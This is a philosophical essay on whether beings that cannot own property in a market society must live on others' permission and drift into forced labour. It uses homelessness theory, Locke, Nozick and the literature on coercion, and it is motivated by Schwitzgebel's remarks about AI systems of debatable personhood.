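# Dependence and de facto slavery: what happens to beings who cannot own property in a market society

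## The claim and the distinctions it needs

Political and legal philosophers have long asked whether a being can live freely without the right to own anything. The question arises in market societies, where most of what a being needs to live belongs to someone, and everyone else has to pay for it or get permission to use it. Laws in such societies have barred slaves and, in many places, married women from holding property in their own names.

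The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) gave a short version of the pessimistic answer in *Debatable AI Persons*, a blog post of 19 December. He wrote that lacking property in a property-based society "is to be fully dependent on the voluntary support ...", and that such dependence "might tend to collapse into slavery as a practical matter". He was discussing AI systems of "debatable personhood", which *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) defined as systems that might reasonably deserve the moral consideration we owe to human beings and might, just as reasonably, fall far short of it. The blog post considers giving them some rights in full and others not at all. One sample package grants free travel and protection against robbery, assault and murder, but withholds property and rescue, so nobody would have to provide what such a being needs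 to survive.

Schwitzgebel makes the remark in one sentence and gives no argument for it. The remark doesn't depend on the being's artificial origin, so if it is true, it should hold for any being that needs things other people own. Most of the available evidence concerns human beings.

The remark contains two claims. The first is that a being without the capacity to own can survive in a market society only through others' voluntary support. "Capacity to own" means the legal power to hold property, including wages, in one's own name and to have courts protect it. The second claim is that this kind of dependence tends to turn into forced labour.

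Schwitzgebel states the two claims with unequal confidence. Lacking property simply "is" dependence, but the claim about slavery is qualified with "might" and "tend". A single well-documented class of exceptions would therefore refute the first claim but not the second. The exceptions would be beings who cannot own anything and yet live securely on something other than goodwill. A duty of support, meaning an enforceable legal obligation to maintain the being, would provide such an exception. So might free access to common land, or possession that neighbours respect by custom without court enforcement. Schwitzgebel's 2023 paper lists the provision of basic goods among the things a person normally deserves. A being that could enforce that entitlement would not depend on anyone's kindness, even if it could not own property.

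A tendency is harder to refute, because one generous supporter does not disprove it, just as one healthy old smoker does not disprove that smoking is harmful. The second step would fail if dependent beings whose supporters could profit from their work ended up in forced labour no more often than comparable beings with means of their own. It would also fail if forced labour among dependent beings had another cause, such as violence or laws against leaving a master, and ended when that cause did, even though the beings were still dependent.

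### What it takes to buy a loaf of bread

Lawyers commonly describe ownership as a bundle of separable rights and powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004), revised in January 2026, lists four parts of ordinary title to a thing: the liberty to use it, the right to exclude others, the power to license others to use it, and the power to transfer it. A being that has to earn its living also needs to be able to keep its earnings and sue anyone who takes them. Some theorists reject the bundle view and hold that property is a single relation between a person and a thing. The dispute makes little difference here, because legal systems do restrict what owners may do. The owner of a building in a historic district, for example, may be free to run it as a hotel but have no right to demolish it.

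To buy a loaf of bread, a woman needs the right to exclude, meaning that others may not simply take her money. She also needs the power to transfer the money to the baker permanently, which she lacks if it legally belongs to someone else. Unless she has an inheritance or a benefactor, she must be able to keep a wage. Buying bread rarely involves the courts, but she depends on their protection, because if anyone could rob her with impunity, she would soon be unable to buy anything.

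Shelter requires more, because a tenant pays now for a roof next month. She needs a promise that a court will enforce, and she needs to be able to keep other people out for the length of the lease. In *Legal Personhood*, the legal theorist Visa Kurki (2023) notes that slaves under antebellum US law could not enter into legally enforceable contracts. Even a slave with cash could not have secured a room this way. Business firms need similar powers. Registration gives a firm the capacity for "property, contract and litigation", and according to Gindis, in *Legal Personhood and the Firm*, a firm could not function properly without it.

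A being needs fairly few property rights to support itself. A law could withhold the power to bequeath an estate, mortgage land or own a factory, or cap wealth as Schwitzgebel suggests, and still leave the being able to support itself. But the right to own clothes and furniture would help very little if the being's wages went to somebody else.

A being that owns nothing can also eat with an owner's permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of such a licence is a dinner invitation, which makes lawful what would otherwise be a trespass. But living on permission is insecure, and Kurki explains why using the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a liberty and a claim, which puts someone else under a duty. Jane is at liberty to look at her neighbour's garden from her house, but the neighbour owes her no view and may put up a tall fence. Similarly, a being that lives on "voluntary support"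 may eat what owners allow it, but they have no legal duty to feed it.

Property law by itself does not oblige anyone to keep granting the permission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, no one in a system of private property is responsible for the overall distribution of resources, and any concern for the poor has to be addressed separately, through public policy. Every modern society also keeps some resources, such as streets and parks, open to all. The first step therefore depends heavily on laws outside property law, which determine who must support whom and how much stays open to all.

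### Owning nothing, being unable to own, being owned

Both steps already appear in Karl Marx's *Critique of the Gotha Programme*. He wrote in 1875 that a man with no property but his labour power must be the slave of those who own the material conditions of labour, and that he "can only work with their permission, hence live only with their permission". Marx's worker owns nothing, but the law lets him keep his wage, and he could buy a cottage if the wage were high enough. Schwitzgebel's phrase about having no property could also describe this worker, but he uses it while discussing whether to withhold the right to own property, so he must mean a being that the law prevents from ever acquiring any.

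Suppose two workers in the same warehouse both start with nothing. Each earns 100 a day, and food and a bed cost 60. The first may keep his wage. After thirty working days he has saved 1,200, enough to live on for twenty days without working, and he can use those days to look for a better job or to hold out against a bad order. The second worker's wage legally belongs to someone else, who chooses to feed and house her. After thirty days she still has nothing. She may move to a different warehouse, but her pay will go to the same person, so she depends on whoever holds the wage, who need not be her employer.

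If the wage falls to 60, the contrast shrinks. The first worker now saves nothing and needs tomorrow's shift almost as badly as she needs her supporter. He still has some choice, since he can take his 60 to another landlord, but being allowed to own property has not made him independent. Both can then usefully be called "propertyless," meaning that they lack independent access to enough resources to meet their basic needs, whether or not the law would allow them to own more.

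Being owned is a separate condition from being unable to own. An owned being is the object of someone's property right, so the owner may sell it or leave it to an heir. People who were owned have usually also been unable to own property, which is probably why the two conditions are confused, but one can occur without the other. Under coverture, the common-law doctrine that in many respects absorbed a married woman's legal status into her husband's, a wife could lose control of property without becoming property herself. Kurki, in *Animals, Slaves, and Corporations*, makes a related distinction between two senses of a legal "thing", one meaning whatever is not a legal person and the other meaning whatever is property. In many legal systems, a wild deer is a thing only in the first sense, because nobody owns it.

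Infants are legal persons and can own a fortune, but they are what Kurki calls passive legal persons, who need others to administer their rights. An infant heir can be rich and still depend wholly on other people to manage the property. Holding title to property therefore does not by itself give a being control of it, and when we use evidence about the right to own, we need to specify which of the two a law granted or withheld.

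### Slavery, forced labour and dependence

De jure slavery exists where the law recognises one person as another's property. De facto slavery is control over a person comparable to an owner's, where the law recognises no ownership of that person. The second idea is easier to dispute, because "slavery" seems to presuppose a property right. In *Under Color of Law*, Scott asks when the word is appropriate if no state formally recognises property in a human being. The usual starting point is the League of Nations definition, which refers to the exercise of "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". Brace reports in *The Politics of Slavery* that this wording does not require an owner to exercise all of these powers.

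Forced labour is work that someone exacts under threat of a penalty from a person who has not offered it voluntarily. It can be brief and limited, as when a landlord makes a tenant bring in one harvest under threat of a beating but does not control the rest of the tenant's life. A slave may spend a year idle and still be a slave. Strictly, "collapse into slavery" is therefore a stronger claim than the second step. Forced labour is still the better test because an observer can usually establish who worked and under what threat more easily than whether someone's control matched an owner's.

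A being is dependent, in the sense used here, when its survival rests on provision that a particular supporter may withdraw. Someone with money who buys bread relies on bakers but is not dependent in this sense, because they can buy from another baker. Between dependence and forced labour lies domination, the condition of being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other ever uses it. A dependent being with a kind supporter may never do unwanted work and still live under domination, and some philosophers would object to its position on that ground alone. The second step goes further and predicts that supporters will use the power to get work. Much of the disagreement over this step is about whether "work or I stop feeding you" counts as a threat of a penalty or only as the end of a favour.

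### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Philosophical argument can show whether dependence follows from the nature of ownership alone or only with further assumptions about common resources and duties of support, but it cannot show how owners behave. Economists can model what a self-interested employer would do with a worker who has a poor outside option, meaning little to fall back on if she refuses the work. Their results depend on the models' assumptions, and a proof that coercion can be profitable does not show how often employers use it.

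Court rulings on slavery record in detail how one person came to control another without owning them. But such cases reach court because something went badly wrong, so nobody can infer from them how many dependent people escaped exploitation. Historical records, by contrast, cover whole legal classes over long periods. Records of slaves and serfs who kept goods by a master's permission are good evidence on whether people can live on possessions they don't legally own, but poor evidence on whether dependence leads to forced labour, because the master already had a claim on their work. People who were legally free but barred from controlling property are closer to the being in Schwitzgebel's remark. Wives under coverture are the obvious example, though marriage carried obligations and affections that a stranger's support would not.

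Natural experiments occur when a reform or an accident changes access to land, the freedom to leave or the right to own for some people but not for similar people. Comparing the two groups identifies causes better than a historical narrative can. However, most of these changes are partial and affect people who could already own something, so applying the results to a being that can own nothing requires a large extrapolation. Field experiments and surveys among dependent workers today have the same weakness to a greater degree, because the workers are generally poor people with the capacity to own. Their findings are therefore relevant to the second step but provide almost no evidence about the first.

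The law treats AI systems as property by default, so they cannot own anything. It is unsettled whether any AI system has interests of its own, or whether a program's need for computing power is enough like a person's need for food for "dependence" to mean the same thing in both cases.

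## Philosophical argument: does a being that cannot own live only by others' permission?

Philosophers who write about homelessness and land have supplied most of the argument that Schwitzgebel left out for the first step, from being unable to own to living on others' voluntary support. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To stay alive, a being has to be somewhere and has to use things, such as food.
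2. In a market society, nearly every place and nearly every useful thing belongs to someone.
3. A being without the capacity to own has no place or thing of its own, and no money to buy or rent one.
4. Nobody may lawfully use what belongs to someone else without the owner's permission.
5. Owners have no duty to give that permission.
6. So such a being can lawfully live only on permission that owners are free to refuse.

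"Permission" covers more than charity here. A farmer who lets the being eat in return for sweeping the yard is also giving permission, and he can end the arrangement tomorrow, because the being has no wage to sue for. (Whether the sweeping is forced work is a question for the second step.)

Premise 1 holds for anything with a body, and premise 3 mostly defines what it means to lack the capacity to own. Premises 2 and 5 are weaker. The "nearly" in premise 2 doesn't support the "only" in the conclusion, and premise 5 is true under some laws and false under others.

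### A place to be

The best-known version of the argument, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's *Homelessness and the Issue of Freedom* (1991), starts from the truism that every action has to happen somewhere. A person who may not enter your garden may not eat lunch there either, and a person who may not be anywhere may not do anything. In a privately owned place, a particular person decides who may be there, and the police will remove anyone that person refuses. Most people may not enter most private places but have one or two from which nobody can remove them on a whim, while a homeless person has none. Some libertarians have proposed selling the streets as well. Waldron argues that this would leave the homeless "comprehensively unfree", because anything they did would depend on some owner choosing not to remove them.

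Waldron disputes the reply that homeless people are free to do what everyone else does and merely lack the means. He thinks this is almost always false, because they are able to climb walls and open doors, but somebody will drag them out again. He also compares owners' right to exclude, which they often don't use, to a law that lets officials crush dissent. Such a law restricts dissidents even when the officials hold back. If he is right, a generous owner is no counterexample to the first step, because a being that sleeps in a barn for thirty years with the farmer's blessing still sleeps there by permission.

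None of this shows that owners do anything wrong. Pomona College teaching notes on Waldron's paper record two students' objection that if owners have a right to exclude the homeless, they do no wrong by exercising it, however bad the result. The first step of the argument is consistent with this objection because it describes how a being lives without blaming anyone.

The philosopher Herbert Spencer had described the same predicament 140 years earlier, in *Social Statics* (1851). He reasoned that if one part of the earth's surface may become private property, so may the next, and eventually the whole. Everyone without land would then be a trespasser, living "by sufferance only", and the landowners could justly expel them from the earth. Spencer used this to argue against private property in land, which he thought broke the law of equal freedom, under which each person may do as he wills so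 long as he doesn't infringe the equal freedom of anyone else. Steiner (1982), in *Land, Liberty and the Early Herbert Spencer*, judges that Spencer's derivation of this law only partly succeeds. But Spencer's description of the landless doesn't depend on the law, so it could be accurate even if the derivation failed.

A different weakness of the description is that it lumps all landless people together. A tenant also occupies land by the landowner's consent, but the landowner gave that consent for a fixed term and can't withdraw it early. The important question is therefore whether a being can obtain permission that binds the person who gives it, as someone with money and the power to make contracts can.

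Christopher Essert, a law professor, thinks Waldron's picture is too simple. In *What Is the Relationship Between Homelessness and the Law?*, he points out that on any given night a homeless person may well find somewhere to sleep, such as an empty lot, a shelter or a friend's couch. The problem is that it is always up to someone else whether they may sleep there and on what conditions. The same goes for holding a child's birthday party or praying in private. Wells, in *Homelessness and Freedom*, illustrates his view with a sister who lives with her brother without a tenancy. Her brother may let her do whatever she wants, but he can withdraw the permission or ask her to leave at any time.

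Essert calls this condition domination, but he doesn't think any single owner is the dominator. Each owner can plausibly say that the homeless person's plight comes from everybody's property rights together. An owner who is turned away from someone else's property can go home, but a homeless person can only go to a place that another owner controls. This is a looser condition than dependence on a particular supporter, which also requires that nobody else would take the being in or that it can't leave.

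Essert concludes that a state which enforces private property must ensure that everyone has a home of their own, whether owned or leased. This would not help a being that the law bars from holding property. The philosophy paper *The Moral Harms of Homelessness* (2025) defines involuntary homelessness as an involuntary lack of the capabilities to obtain "(property rights over) permanent housing". If the property rights are the essential part, a being that cannot own property would count as homeless for life, even if it lived in a comfortable flat.

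### The power to say no

The same reasoning extends from places to everything else a person needs. The political theorist Karl Widerquist (2013) makes the case with a story in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income*. A student driving home to Nevada passes the Small Casino. The odds favour the house, but anyone who dislikes the games can drive on, because there is open desert for hundreds of miles. The casino grows every year. By the time the student comes home for good, it covers the whole state, and no one there can sleep or eat without its permission.

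The Big Casino consists of many small houses. The student is free to leave any of them, but he is still inside the Big Casino and has to work for one house or another to eat. Reformers then take over and turn it into a democratic cooperative that shares its products more fairly, but the student still can't eat unless he works for it. Widerquist concludes that replacing private owners with a public one doesn't make the student free if he still has to serve the owner to survive.

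Widerquist calls people like the student "propertyless" because they lack independent access to what they need. By this definition, a man who owns a coat and a bicycle is propertyless if he couldn't live on them. Early hunter-gatherers had no exclusive rights in land, but they were not propertyless, because they could use enough of it to live. The definition is part of Widerquist's theory of freedom, in which a free person, unlike a slave or a prisoner, has the power to refuse active cooperation with other people. He calls this "the power to say no" and argues that nobody has it if refusing everyone means going hungry. He also rejects the idea that propertylessness results from free exchange, since nobody asked the propertyless to agree to the rules that keep them off the land.

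His remedy is a basic income, an unconditional payment large enough to cover basic needs. The usual objection is that people who choose not to work would be living off those who do. The political philosopher John Rawls argued that surfers who refuse to contribute have already taken more than their share of leisure. Widerquist (2009), in *Jeremy Waldron and the Basic Income Debate*, answers that the objection assumes everyone agrees the economic system is just. If they don't agree, refusing to work for it can be political dissent as well as laziness.

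Widerquist writes about people who may own things but don't own enough. In the Big Casino, the student can buy his own piece of Nevada if he earns the money, and Widerquist grants that many workers do accumulate property over their lives. A being that cannot own could never buy in, however long it worked, so the story understates its predicament. The remedy doesn't work for it either. Suppose the state pays everyone 60 a day, just enough for food and a bed. A destitute woman who may own things can now turn down any job, and if she manages on 50, she will have saved 600 after sixty days. If the state pays the same 60 to a being that cannot own, the money belongs to someone else as soon as it arrives, and that person may or may not spend it on the being. If the payments follow the being from one household to another, whoever currently receives them also has a reason to stop it from leaving.

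The state could instead provide a room and meals directly. *Property and the Power to Say No* (Widerquist, 2006), the thesis behind the book, considers provision in cash, in kind and in raw resources, and presents basic income as only one way to secure unconditional access to property. A being with a guaranteed room and meals wouldn't be propertyless by Widerquist's definition, which requires independent access but not title. He makes the same point about the atmosphere, which everybody can breathe though nobody owns it. His theory therefore supports the claim that a free being needs secure access to enough resources, but it doesn't show that the being must be able to own them.

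Provision in kind has drawbacks that cash doesn't. A being that is given its meals can't skip lunch and save the money, or buy from a better cook. A legislature might try to fix this with a credit that only the being could spend. But if courts protected the balance and the being could exchange it for bread, the credit would be the being's own money, and the legislature would have granted it a small capacity to own.

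### Living on what is open to all

Waldron gives an exception to the first step. Streets, parks and the space under bridges are common property, which anyone may use without a particular person's permission. He says that homeless people are free only to the extent that their society is, in this sense, communist. Beings that cannot own property can also use common property, if the law lets them move about.

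The public still makes rules for these places. Some, such as the ban on selling narcotics, apply everywhere. Others, such as rules against obstructing the pavement, stop one user from crowding out the rest. Waldron worries most about rules that forbid people to do in public what they may lawfully do at home. A ban on sleeping in the park may leave a homeless person with no lawful place to sleep, while a householder can still sleep at home. Milas recounts in *Property, Power, and the Homeless* that Texas outlawed camping in public spaces in 2021. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled in *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* that enforcing such bans, even against people with no other shelter, is not cruel and unusual punishment.

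According to Wells, Essert thinks that life in public space is also "up to" others, because the public sets the rules. That is true, but the public has less power over a being than a host does. A brother can put his sister out of his home because she annoyed him, while a city that wants to remove one particular being has to pass a rule that applies to everybody or break the rules it has.

Streets provide a place to be but very little food. Common land could provide food, as it did for Widerquist's hunter-gatherers, and eating requires much less than full ownership. A dinner guest eats food that she never bought, and once she has swallowed it, nobody can take it back without assaulting her. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke seems to disagree. In *The Second Treatise of Government*, he argues that fruit or venison from common land must become a man's own before it can do him any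 good. If that meant full ownership, a being that could own nothing could not eat there. But in his first treatise, Locke finds it hard to see what property in animals could be other than a "liberty of using them".

A being that was free to pick berries and legally protected from assault could therefore feed itself all summer. Winter would be harder, because the law would not recognise any food it stored as its own. If it made jam, anyone could lawfully take the jars while it was out. Neighbours might leave the jars alone by custom, but the being would then be relying on their goodwill.

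Common land makes the word "only" in the first step wrong, since a being could live on it without any owner's support. In practice it would help few beings in a market society, where little that they need is open to all. The exception also shrinks whenever a legislature closes a park or a landowner encloses a wood.

### Provision that nobody may withhold

The remaining exceptions all work by making premise 5 false, so that somebody does have a duty to provide.

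Public provision is an exception only if it comes as a right. Waldron notes that public shelters are dangerous and have far too few beds, and on Essert's account a resident has no legal right to stay in one. Someone who lives in such a shelter still lives by permission of the state or a charity. Provision that depends on working, as in Widerquist's cooperative, has the same problem. But if the law entitles a being to food and shelter unconditionally, an official who refuses them breaks the law, and providing support is no longer voluntary.

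Writers with different views of property have treated support for the poor as something owed to them. Widerquist reads Waldron's book *The Right to Private Property* as showing that any system which excludes people from property owes them at least subsistence. *The Right to the Use of the Earth*, an edition of Spencer's 1851 chapter with passages from his later work, presents him as a partial convert to private landholding. By 1891 he argued that anyone who counts what the people lost through private ownership of land must also count the poor relief they have received since 1601, as a share of the returns. That makes relief look more like compensation than a gift, though it doesn't by itself give any particular pauper a claim that a court would enforce.

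A duty of support can also fall on private individuals. Locke argued for a very broad one in the First Treatise of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He was answering Sir Robert Filmer, who had derived the absolute power of kings from God's gift of the earth to Adam. Locke thought the most plausible argument for Filmer's view was that the owner of the whole world could starve anyone who refused to obey him. He replied in section 42 that God never gave anyone property on such terms, and that a person in extreme want, with no other means to live, has "a right to the surplusage" of other people's goods. He wrote that withholding relief to make a needy man one's vassal is no more just than holding a dagger to his throat and offering him death or slavery.

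If Locke is right, premise 5 is morally false, and the owners in Waldron's fully private society would have a duty to let the homeless eat. But the first step concerns what happens to a being under actual laws, and in section 42 Locke calls the owner's refusal a sin without mentioning a court that would enforce the right. The right also covers only necessities, taken from someone else's surplus, and Locke gives it to "brothers", God's human children. He thought of animals as things that people may use and destroy. Extending the right to other beings would require a different argument, perhaps one based on need alone.

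Locke's treatment of children poses a more direct challenge to the first step. Locke argues that because children are born unable to provide for themselves, they have a right to maintenance from their parents, including comforts as well as bare subsistence where the parents can afford them. He appeals to "the law of the land" as well as the law of God. A parent who stops feeding a child violates that right, and the state can punish the parent and place the child with someone else.

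A trust could also support a being that cannot own property. A trustee owns the assets but must use them for someone else's benefit, and a court can enforce that duty. A rich woman might put a house and a fund in trust for such a being. She makes the gift voluntarily, but if it is irrevocable, she can't later take it back. The being then depends on her past generosity and the trustee's legal duty, so it doesn't need anyone to keep being generous.

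English and American law usually treats a beneficiary's interest in a trust as a kind of property, so a being that could own nothing at all couldn't hold such an interest. Many US states have solved this problem for pets. An owner can leave money in trust for an animal's care, and a court can appoint a person to enforce the trust on the animal's behalf. Such an arrangement is therefore legally possible, but trustees can be negligent or dishonest, and historical trusts for people barred from controlling property did not always protect them.

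### Infants, animals and independence

Infants and domesticated animals show that a being can survive for years without using any property of its own. Most infants own next to nothing but grow up because their parents feed them, as the law requires. Animals are a better test of the argument's first step because the law doesn't let them own anything. A dairy cow can live for years on hay that belongs to the farmer.

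The cow is less secure than the infant, however. Laws against cruelty in many countries make it an offence to starve an animal in one's care, but they commonly let the owner sell it or have it killed painlessly. Under such laws, a farmer must feed his cow while he keeps her, but he doesn't have to keep her once she stops giving milk. A duty of support frees a being from dependence only if it lasts as long as the being's need does, or passes to somebody else when the first supporter gives it up.

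A stray cat that lives on scraps behind a restaurant needs nobody's permission. It survives because cats don't obey trespass law and people seldom enforce it against them. A person can live this way too, at least for a while, as Essert's sleeper in the empty lot does. The first step is therefore best read as a claim about lawful survival. A being that lives by not getting caught doesn't need permission, but it is constantly exposed to removal or punishment.

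It is harder to say whether a being could be independent without owning anything. Locke described natural freedom as acting "without asking leave, or depending upon the will of any other man". Infants lack that freedom, however well the law protects their supply of food, because other people decide what they eat, where they live and when they go to bed. But infants who own a fortune lack it too, so infants can't show whether a lack of property makes a being dependent. A better test would be a competent adult who cannot own anything but has an enforceable right to be maintained.

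Suppose an adult who cannot own property has a lifelong legal right to a room and three meals a day, whether or not it works. It can refuse every job without going hungry, so it has most of what Widerquist means by the power to say no. But it lacks what Essert thinks a home provides, a space where it decides who comes in and what happens. A legislature could give it the right to lock out everyone, including the provider, but the right to exclude others from a place for a fixed period is the core of a lease, which Essert counts as property. Independence in Widerquist's sense therefore seems possible without ownership, but independence in Essert's sense is not, because the control it requires is itself a property right.

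The adult with guaranteed meals depends on judges and officials to uphold its right, but that alone does not mean it lives by others' permission. A millionaire's title to her house is also worthless if no court will enforce it, and nobody would describe her as living on voluntary support. The millionaire, however, can hire a lawyer to start a case. A being that can neither pay a lawyer nor sue in its own name needs a guardian to act for it, and if the guardian is only a volunteer, the being depends on the guardian's goodwill instead of the supporter's. A public official with a legal duty to act would mostly solve this problem, provided that someone else could compel the official to do the job.

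### What survives of the first step

The first step, as Schwitzgebel stated it, is too strong. A being without property in a property-based society might still live on common land or have a legal claim to its upkeep, so it need not depend fully on voluntary support. A weaker, conditional claim still holds. If a being cannot own property, if resources open to everyone would not keep it alive, and if nobody can enforce a claim to its upkeep against a parent, a state or a trustee, then it can lawfully live only as long as some owner chooses to provide for it.

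A destitute person who can own property may also meet the last two conditions on the day she loses her job, but she can end her dependence by working if the wage is above subsistence. A being that cannot own property stays dependent until someone changes the law or gives it an enforceable claim. A being with only the rights in Schwitzgebel's sample package would be dependent in this way unless it could live on what it found in public places or some other law gave it a claim to support.

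## Philosophical argument: when does dependence make work forced?

Suppose a farmer is feeding a being that cannot own anything. Nobody has a duty to support it, and it couldn't survive on the resources open to everyone. The farmer says, "Work for me or I stop keeping you alive," and the being starts working. This is forced labour if the farmer's words amount to a threat of a penalty and the being has not offered its work voluntarily. Philosophers disagree about both conditions. Most of them were thinking of ordinary wage workers, who may keep what they earn, so a theory can imply different answers for the worker and the being.

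### Threats, offers and the baseline

The modern debate starts from the American philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay *Coercion*. Nozick thought that people coerce one another with threats, not offers. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) explains that, under Nozick's test, a proposal is a threat only if it makes the consequences of someone's action considerably worse than they would otherwise have been. A robber who demands a walker's money or her life is threatening her, because without him she would have kept both. A baker who asks two coins for a loaf is making an offer, since a customer who walks away is no worse off than before.

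The test depends on the baseline, the situation we compare the proposal with. If the farmer has fed the being for two years and asked for nothing, the baseline includes food, so his proposal is a threat to take the food away. If the being turned up starving at his gate this morning, the baseline doesn't include food, so the same proposal is an offer.

Nozick also allowed a second baseline, the course of events that morality requires. He imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does an unpleasant job. This is better than an ordinary day for the slave, but Nozick still found it coercive, because the owner shouldn't beat the slave at all, or own him. In another of his cases, a drug dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 demands that the addict also do a disagreeable task. We may suppose that morality requires the dealer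 to supply nothing, yet this proposal also looks like a threat. Nozick therefore used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which is the moral one for the slave and the usual one for the addict.

Under this rule, the farmer is making a threat if he has been feeding the being for nothing or has a moral duty to feed it. His proposal is an offer only if the being arrived hungry and he owes it nothing.

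The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that if past behaviour is the baseline, every price rise counts as a threat. Zimmerman agrees that this can't be right. If the customer can get a better price from another seller, the new price is merely unattractive, whatever the shop used to charge. The farmer can use this defence only if someone else would feed the being on easier terms.

Alan Wertheimer, another American philosopher, relied much more heavily on morality. In *Coercion* (1987), he drew on American court decisions about contracts, confessions and plea bargains, and concluded that a proposal coerces someone if it leaves her no reasonable alternative and the proposer has no right to make it. The baseline is normally what the recipient is entitled to. *Notes to Coercion*, which accompanies the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on the subject, adds that Wertheimer thought several baselines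 useful, depending on what is at issue. A court deciding whether to hold someone to a promise may need a different baseline from a neighbour deciding whether to blame the farmer.

The being has no reasonable alternative to sweeping, so for Wertheimer, whether it is coerced depends on whether the farmer owes it food. If he does, he is demanding work for food it already had a right to, and otherwise he is only offering a harsh trade. A purely legal baseline would have a perverse result, because the less the law obliged anyone to support the being, the fewer demands would count as threats. Wertheimer's baseline is moral, so he could hold that the farmer has a duty to rescue a starving creature even where no statute requires it. But anyone who denies that duty will also deny that the farmer is coercing the being.

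Zimmerman thinks it is backwards to make coercion depend on prior rights and wrongs. He holds that coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, by putting someone in a position that she strongly wanted to avoid. Socialists and defenders of laissez-faire have long argued about whether capitalism coerces workers, and both sides assumed that they were arguing about freedom. If coercion depended on prior rights and wrongs, they would have to settle whether capitalism is just before they could say whether it coerces anyone, and by then nobody would care about the question of coercion.

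Zimmerman's alternative allows some offers to be coercive. The encyclopedia entry *Coercive Wage Offers*, which shares its title with his article, quotes his two conditions. The workers must strongly prefer some other situation that is technologically and economically feasible when the offer is made, and the capitalists must be preventing them from having it. Suppose a man kidnaps someone and takes him to an island where the only way to eat is to work in the kidnapper's factory. The kidnapper's wage offer is coercive because he is keeping his victim from going home. If another factory owner, who had no part in the kidnapping, offers the same miserable wage, Zimmerman would say that this owner exploits the victim without coercing him.

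The legal scholar Lawrence Alexander replied that capitalists could always give their capital to the workers, who would prefer that, so every wage offer would count as coercive. Zimmerman answered that an owner who merely guards his factory against seizure isn't "preventing" anything in the relevant sense. This answer blocks Alexander's conclusion, but it requires a way to tell which kinds of prevention count, and that seems hard to do without relying on a view about who is entitled to the factory.

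The being's case avoids part of this dispute, because the alternative it would prefer is plainly feasible. It would keep its own wage, as human workers on the next farm already do. But the law prevents this, and if the farmer had nothing to do with the law, he is like the second factory owner. If he campaigned for the law, or warns his neighbours not to take the being in, he is more like the kidnapper.

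### Rights and acceptable alternatives

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asked the slightly different question of whether a person with only bad options chooses voluntarily. He imagined twenty-six men and twenty-six women who all want to marry and agree on how desirable each member of the other sex is. The most desirable pair marry, then the next, until the last man and the last woman can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick says that these two marry voluntarily, even though each would have preferred any of the other twenty-five, because those people had every right to choose someone else.

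He applies the same reasoning to a worker, Z, who must work or starve. Z works voluntarily if everyone from A to Y acted voluntarily and within their rights. Limits set by nature don't make an action involuntary either. A man may walk somewhere voluntarily even if he would rather fly there unaided.

For the being, "everyone from A to Y" includes the legislators who barred it from owning anything. Nozick believed that people own themselves and are entitled to what they earn, and he considered taxing earnings to be on a par with forced labour. If the being has the same rights, a law that gives its entire wage to someone else violates them, and its sweeping is not voluntary even by Nozick's standard. If it has no such rights, nobody has wronged it and it sweeps voluntarily. We therefore can't use Nozick's test to determine whether the work is voluntary until we have decided whether the being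 ought to be able to own things, which is often the point in dispute.

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher who spent much of his career answering Nozick, thought the definition implausible in any case, because it implies that a rightly imprisoned burglar is not forced to stay in prison.

Serena Olsaretti, a political philosopher, developed a rival definition in *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998) and *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004). On her account, a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. It makes no difference whether a criminal, a law-abiding owner or the weather removed the alternatives. In one of her examples, Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. Nobody would stop her leaving, but she stays because she would die out there, so she doesn't stay voluntarily. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by electrified wire and couldn't get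 out, but she stays voluntarily because she loves the place.

If the being sweeps because it would otherwise starve, the work is nonvoluntary under Olsaretti's definition, even if the farmer has done nothing wrong. If it enjoys sweeping and would do it anyway, it works voluntarily, even though it has no alternative. An outsider can't tell from the clean yard why the being sweeps. One way to find out would be to guarantee the being its meals and see whether it kept sweeping.

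A difficulty for Olsaretti's definition is that people accept some very good things only because they have no alternative. A patient may agree to an operation only because she would die without it, yet nobody thinks the surgeon forces her. Olsaretti can accept this, because her definition concerns the chooser's reasons and doesn't imply that anyone forced the choice. In her sense, a castaway who fishes to stay alive doesn't fish voluntarily either, though nobody is forcing him. So if Olsaretti is right, the hungry being's work is not voluntary, but we still have to show that the farmer's proposal is a threat.

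### Property law as compulsion

Nozick's worker faces a choice between work and starvation because other people have used their property rights. Robert Hale, an American lawyer and economist, had argued half a century earlier that those rights are themselves a form of compulsion. *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) reviews a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted a government that forced nobody to work and stopped private individuals from compelling one another.

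Hale reasons much as Waldron later did about the homeless. If a man has no money and refuses every job, property law forbids him to eat any food, farm any land or use the equipment he would need to make things to sell, unless the owners agree. The owners will lift these prohibitions only if he works for one of them, so Hale concludes that it is the law that "coerces him into wage-work under penalty of starvation".

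Hale didn't think this discredited property. A customer who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts is also yielding to coercion in his sense, since she can't legally eat them otherwise. Workers coerce their employers, too, by threatening to leave. *Are Markets Coercive?*, a recent libertarian essay, observes that progressive legal scholars and post-liberal conservatives such as Sohrab Ahmari now quote Hale to indict capitalism. But Hale wrote that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. In his later essay *Bargaining, Duress, and Economic Liberty*, he claimed only that freedom of contract had involved more coercion, and a larger role for law, than people generally realised.

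A word that covers both peanuts and starvation is too broad to identify which work is forced. Hale's comparison of free workers with slaves is more useful here. An employer has to feed his workers enough to keep them efficient, as he feeds his horses. Anything he gives them beyond that comes from generosity or from fear that they will go elsewhere or stop working. A slave owner may feed his slaves reluctantly, but he is giving in to a fact of nature, not to anybody's will.

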